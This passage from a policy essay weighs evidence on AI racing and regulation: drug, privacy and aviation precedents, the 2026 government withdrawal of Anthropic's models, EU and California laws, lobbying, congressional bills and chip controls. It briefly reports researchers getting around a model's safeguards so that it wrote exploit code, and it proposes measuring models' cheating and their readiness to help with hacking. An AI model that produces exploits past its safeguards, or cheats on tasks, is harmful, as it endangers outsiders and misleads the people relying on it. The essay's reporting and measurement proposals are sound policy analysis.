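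The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals have not stopped. If the effect grew in proportion to the delay, Anthropic would have to delay training for about 17 months to postpone dangerous capabilities by one month.

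Anthropic's delay shows that a leading developer has some freedom to slow down. Accelerationists can cite it as evidence that competition has not forced Anthropic to go as fast as it can, and that a company can judge for itself when it needs more time. But Anthropic announced the delay three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, when waiting was easier for it than for a company that was behind. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept to the delay after a rival overtook it.

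For longtermists, the estimate supports a rule that covers all developers, since one developer's restraint barely changes when the danger arrives. But this may undervalue the delay, because six weeks of security work could stop someone from stealing the next model, even if rivals reach the same capabilities at almost the same time.

### Finding a better comparison

Surprise releases could provide a natural experiment, because a developer cannot control when a rival launches a new model. Outside auditors could record how many days of testing each model receives and which planned tests the developer skips, then compare models that were nearly ready when a rival launched with models that were nearly ready at quieter times. Regularly shorter testing after a rival's launch would be strong evidence that racing reduces safety, while no change in testing would weaken the longtermist case.

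Researchers could also repeat the race experiment with some participants playing alone and others facing one, two or five rivals. In half of the games, a setback could take money from bystanders instead of the winner. This would show whether more rivals make people less careful, and whether they are less careful when bystanders lose the money.

A marketplace such as OpenRouter could test whether buyers want more honest models by showing cheating rates beside prices to a random half of its customers. If those customers switched to more honest models, publishing test results would solve part of the problem. If they kept buying the cheapest model, better information would not be enough. The marketplace could run the same test with a measure of harm to outsiders, such as how readily a model helps with hacking, though there is more reason to doubt that customers would switch in that case.

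The accord's signatories could test their auditors by letting some developers choose their own and assigning auditors to others at random. If the assigned auditors found many more faults than the chosen ones did in similar models, the developers who chose their own would be seeking leniency, as New York's drivers did.

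## How well governments have regulated, and at what cost

If competition makes developers careless, regulation is justified only where regulators would do better. Regulators can fail by approving something harmful or by blocking something useful. They have more reason to fear approving something harmful, because its victims know who hurt them, while people who would have gained from a blocked product rarely find out.

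### Fewer new drugs, fewer new apps

In 1962 the US Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines worked, as well as that they were safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law, but only about 16 a year afterwards. He also used sales to check whether the law had kept useless drugs off the market. If it had, sales of new drugs should have held up better after 1962 than before, because doctors should gradually give up on drugs that don't work. He found little sign of this, and estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on their prescriptions would have.

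Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell abroad too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the number of new drugs per dollar of research in the United States and Britain. Over the 1960s it fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. If the American figure would have fallen threefold without the law, as Britain's did, the law still halved American research productivity.

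Peltzman's method also relies on doctors noticing which drugs work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. It judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 31%, though doctors had prescribed many of them for years. So the law probably did more good than Peltzman thought. Some of its harm came from slow reviews rather than from the standard. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved over the next decade.

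Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Few people had used the apps that disappeared. The bigger loss came from apps that were never launched, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If one new app in 1,000 becomes a hit, cutting launches from 100,000 to 50,000 means 50 fewer hits. Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law would reduce consumer surplus from apps by about a third in the long run.

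This estimate leaves out any gains in privacy. The law also applied to nearly every app at once, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison, and other changes in Google's store could explain some of the exits.

These costs came from rules that applied to every newcomer. Testing a dozen frontier models a year probably wouldn't halve the number of developers, since anyone who can spend billions on training can afford the tests. Rules that extended to the thousands of small companies building products on those models would be more likely to have an effect like the GDPR's.

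### Cheap fares and safe planes

Until 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board set air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start a scheduled domestic airline, and granted none. This is a strong example for accelerationists of a regulator protecting the companies already in business.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended federal control of fares and market entry, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power over safety. The median fare fell by almost 40% after inflation between 1980 and 2005, according to the Government Accountability Office. Better aircraft would have cut fares somewhat anyway. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that the reform itself cut them by roughly a fifth.

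Flying also became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. No large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, when a jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The record shows that safety can improve amid fierce price competition, but not how much regulators contributed, because better engines, instruments and training explain much of the improvement.

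Competition still put pressure on safety. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, tended to have more accidents. Competitive pressure on manufacturers had worse results.

In 2011 American Airlines was about to order hundreds of Airbus's new fuel-efficient jets. Boeing responded by updating its old 737 rather than designing a new aircraft. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. It had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new.

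The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents who did this work reported undue pressure. After a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. China grounded the model two days before the FAA did.

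This is a warning for AI, where most of the people who understand the newest models work for the developers. But few people concluded from the MAX that airlines should certify their own planes, and in 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf. The Chinese decision also suggests that having more than one regulator helps, since others can act when the main one is too close to its industry.

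### How Washington withdrew two models

Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China, according to Newsday (2026). The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

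Ten days later, a government order led Anthropic to take two models off the market. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone. This was the first time a government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

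The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports instead that the technique had made Fable identify some software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. It adds that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7.

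Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

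OpenAI was more compliant. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, whatever the order calls them. The think tank leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the pro-innovation Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view in June.

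A developer that waits for official permission before a release is in effect working under a licence, even if no statute requires one. But the legal basis is much weaker than a licensing law would be. Just Security notes that compulsory permits would need authority from Congress. The Commerce Department's letter treated access to a model as an export, although a user abroad receives only the model's answers, not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading a "considerable stretch". It also points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict every foreign national.

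Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Bove observes that open conflict with the administration could have obstructed the share sale. The government can exert a good deal of control without clear legal authority because a developer usually loses more from a long fight than from a short delay.

### Expertise, favouritism and secrecy

The government had people who could judge the evidence. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and has published evaluations of Chinese ones, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, a careful review before 12 June might have led to a quiet repair instead of a worldwide shutdown.

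But the June order gave these experts a small role. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA take the lead, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

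Anthropic had reason to suspect favouritism. The Pentagon had already labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the aim was to hurt a company the administration disliked. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned when Trump signed the June order that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic.

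Officials may simply have been alarmed by what the new models could do, since the government also held back GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had much better relations with the Pentagon. However, OpenAI negotiated a preview, while Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Without published standards, outsiders can't tell whether the difference reflected the risk, Anthropic's alleged refusal to cooperate or a grudge.

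The secrecy continued after the dispute ended. White House staff discussed the voluntary framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August, but the administration would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly.

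The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government agreed to a deal over the request that month (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*), but on 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

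Keeping the hacking tests themselves secret makes sense, because developers could tune their models to pass them and criminals could learn from them. But as the Cato Institute (2026) argues, this does not justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Developers need to know both to prepare for the rules.

### Europe and California

Europe and California have published rules that are still hard to evaluate. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin fining them up to 3% of worldwide revenue in August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion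 would be about $1.5 billion.

Another part of the act sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed these duties by 16 months, although the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies will avoid the cost of complying for longer, and it will take longer to learn how large that cost is.

The forecasts differ mainly over how many companies will pay. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up, and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, used the study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. Researchers who worked on the study objected that most AI systems would not be high-risk and that many companies already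 had a quality management system. Even if few companies had to pay, a set-up cost of €250,000 would hurt a small startup much more than a frontier developer.

California passed a lighter law, SB 53, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Since January 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

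Complying with SB 53 probably takes little more than a few employees' time, since the leading developers already published safety frameworks. But the penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes. To deter a company of that size from breaking its promises, customers or courts would have to punish it much more heavily than the state can.

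The law also lets each developer write most of its own standards, which makes violations hard to prove. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation, and the dispute was over what the company had meant by the framework's wording.

The federal government also threatens state laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. A company that operates nationally might gain from one rule instead of fifty, but it would have no rule to follow if the state laws were blocked and not replaced.

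### Lobbying for rules and against them

There is evidence for accelerationists' suspicion that large developers ask for regulation because it will hurt smaller rivals, and also for longtermists' suspicion that these developers spend money to prevent regulation that would reduce their profits.

It is easier for a company to support licensing in general than a particular licence that delays its own product. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. A month later, Time magazine obtained documents showing that OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act that would have affected the company. When Washington delayed GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

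Anthropic's record fits the capture theory less well. Days before the government withdrew Anthropic's models, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous ones. After losing access to its models for more than two weeks, Anthropic still asked for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. The government's use of such a power had just hurt Anthropic more than any other company, though Anthropic's revenue might help it survive strong rules more easily than its rivals.

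The August framework shows how capture can happen without anyone planning it. In an open letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, also reports critics' fears that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Yet the framework, as reported, favours smaller rivals in one way. It does not cover open models, so Moonshot and DeepSeek avoid the possible 30-day delay that covered companies face.

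Political spending has mostly come from opponents of regulation. Leading the Future, an accelerationist campaign group whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports safeguards. According to Leicht's *Failing the Future*, Leading the Future hoped to repeat the success of the cryptocurrency industry, which had frightened politicians by helping to defeat a few of its critics. The group singled out Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI law. Leicht thinks the attacks raised Bores's profile and brought him donations.

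The AI industry's campaign spending seems to have achieved little in the November midterms. Its campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), though AI seems to have decided few races. Leicht had warned that accelerationists who only delay regulation would have no influence over it when it came. By late June, some technology companies had already begun to miss Biden-style rules, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Companies can benefit more from predictable rules than from leniency that an official might withdraw.

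### What the bills in Congress would allow

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further, as Reason reported in November.

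| Proposal | What else the state could do | Nearest form of regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | It would set no binding federal safety standards | Testing, with a power to block |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Decide whether each advanced model may go on sale | Licensing |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put evaluators inside companies, hold developers liable for models' unintended harm to third parties, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Testing and liability, with a possible cap |
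| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development | Ban |

The FRONTIER Act would be the mildest for developers, but a power to block models that isn't tied to binding standards could leave officials with much of the discretion they used in June. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary and to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Those safeguards would have helped Anthropic more than a milder rule would have.

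The MONITOR Act changes what happens when officials do nothing. A regulator that can only block models has to act to stop a release, whereas one that must approve them can stop it by being slow. Suppose the second kind of regulator has two teams that each take 30 days to review a model. They can handle about 24 models a year, so if developers submit 40 a year, the backlog grows by 16 each year, and developers with good contacts will try to jump the queue. The FDA's experience suggests that more reviewers would solve much of this problem, but AI companies pay the same experts far more than a government agency does.

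The SAFE AI Act deals best with risks that begin before release, because its evaluators would work inside the companies. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's main example of a race. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also adopt its point of view, as aviation inspectors sometimes have.

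None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### When rivals abroad are free

A national rule loses much of its value if foreign developers ignore it and catch up. RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned in June that limits on American models could let Chinese rivals win. The best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind the frontier in early December. If every closed American model had to wait 30 days and Chinese developers lost no time, the lag would shrink to about 63 days. The United States would therefore keep its lead if reviews were short, but would lose it if a pause lasted several months.

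The United States' lead in computing power gives it more room to regulate than the release dates suggest. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 15% for China, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. Epoch AI estimated in November that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

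Chinese developers had partly made up the difference by renting advanced chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times. A developer's latest model is on average half a release interval old, so going from six months to a year between releases would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, which is as much as the lead in early December.

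China has ways to adapt. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's latest chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models. Running a model is easier than training one, but a country that expects to lose access to foreign chips also has more reason to build its own. The rule may therefore give the United States more time to put safety measures in place without making China any more willing to adopt its own.

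Restricting chips would make a domestic safety rule easier to sustain, but it could reduce competition at home, where Chinese open models hold down the prices of mid-range closed ones. That competition is one of the main checks on the companies that the rule covers.

Chip controls cannot recall a model whose weights are already public, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work at the right chokepoints. Regulating a release directly is harder, even within the United States. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

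Washington's framework thus covers closed models, which a developer can switch off within hours, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. That makes sense as a way to protect American open-weight developers, and closed models usually reach dangerous abilities first. But if an ability is too dangerous to release, reviewing only closed models may delay its spread by little more than the time open-weight models take to catch up. Protecting people after that would depend on the defences Buterin wants or on an agreement with China. China's government may have some interest in limits too, since in October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, though the draft exempts technology that is already public.

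### Keeping score of the regulators

Congress could require the government to publish each decision to delay a model, with its reasons, six months after making it. Independent testers could then check whether the dangerous ability was new or already present in older models. They could also count the serious faults that emerged in models the government had approved. These checks would help show how often the regulator delayed harmless models, causing the kind of loss Peltzman described, and how often it approved faulty ones, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

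The same records would help to detect favouritism. If two developers' models had similar test results, their reviews should take about the same time. A large difference that followed a company's political donations or its disputes with the Pentagon would be strong evidence of abuse. Similar review times would make licensing easier for accelerationists to accept.

Researchers could use the delay to Europe's rules to gather the missing evidence on compliance costs. They could start counting new companies now, in both the EU and Britain, in the high-risk categories, such as recruitment software, and in similar categories that the rules don't cover. That comparison was not possible in the GDPR study. If the number of new companies fell only in the covered EU categories once the duties began, the rules would probably be the cause.

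The most useful measurement of foreign competition is the change in China's lag on private tests over the year after the November chip rule. If the lag grows to six months or more, the United States could make safety reviews considerably longer without losing its lead. If it stays at three months, long pauses will need China's agreement.
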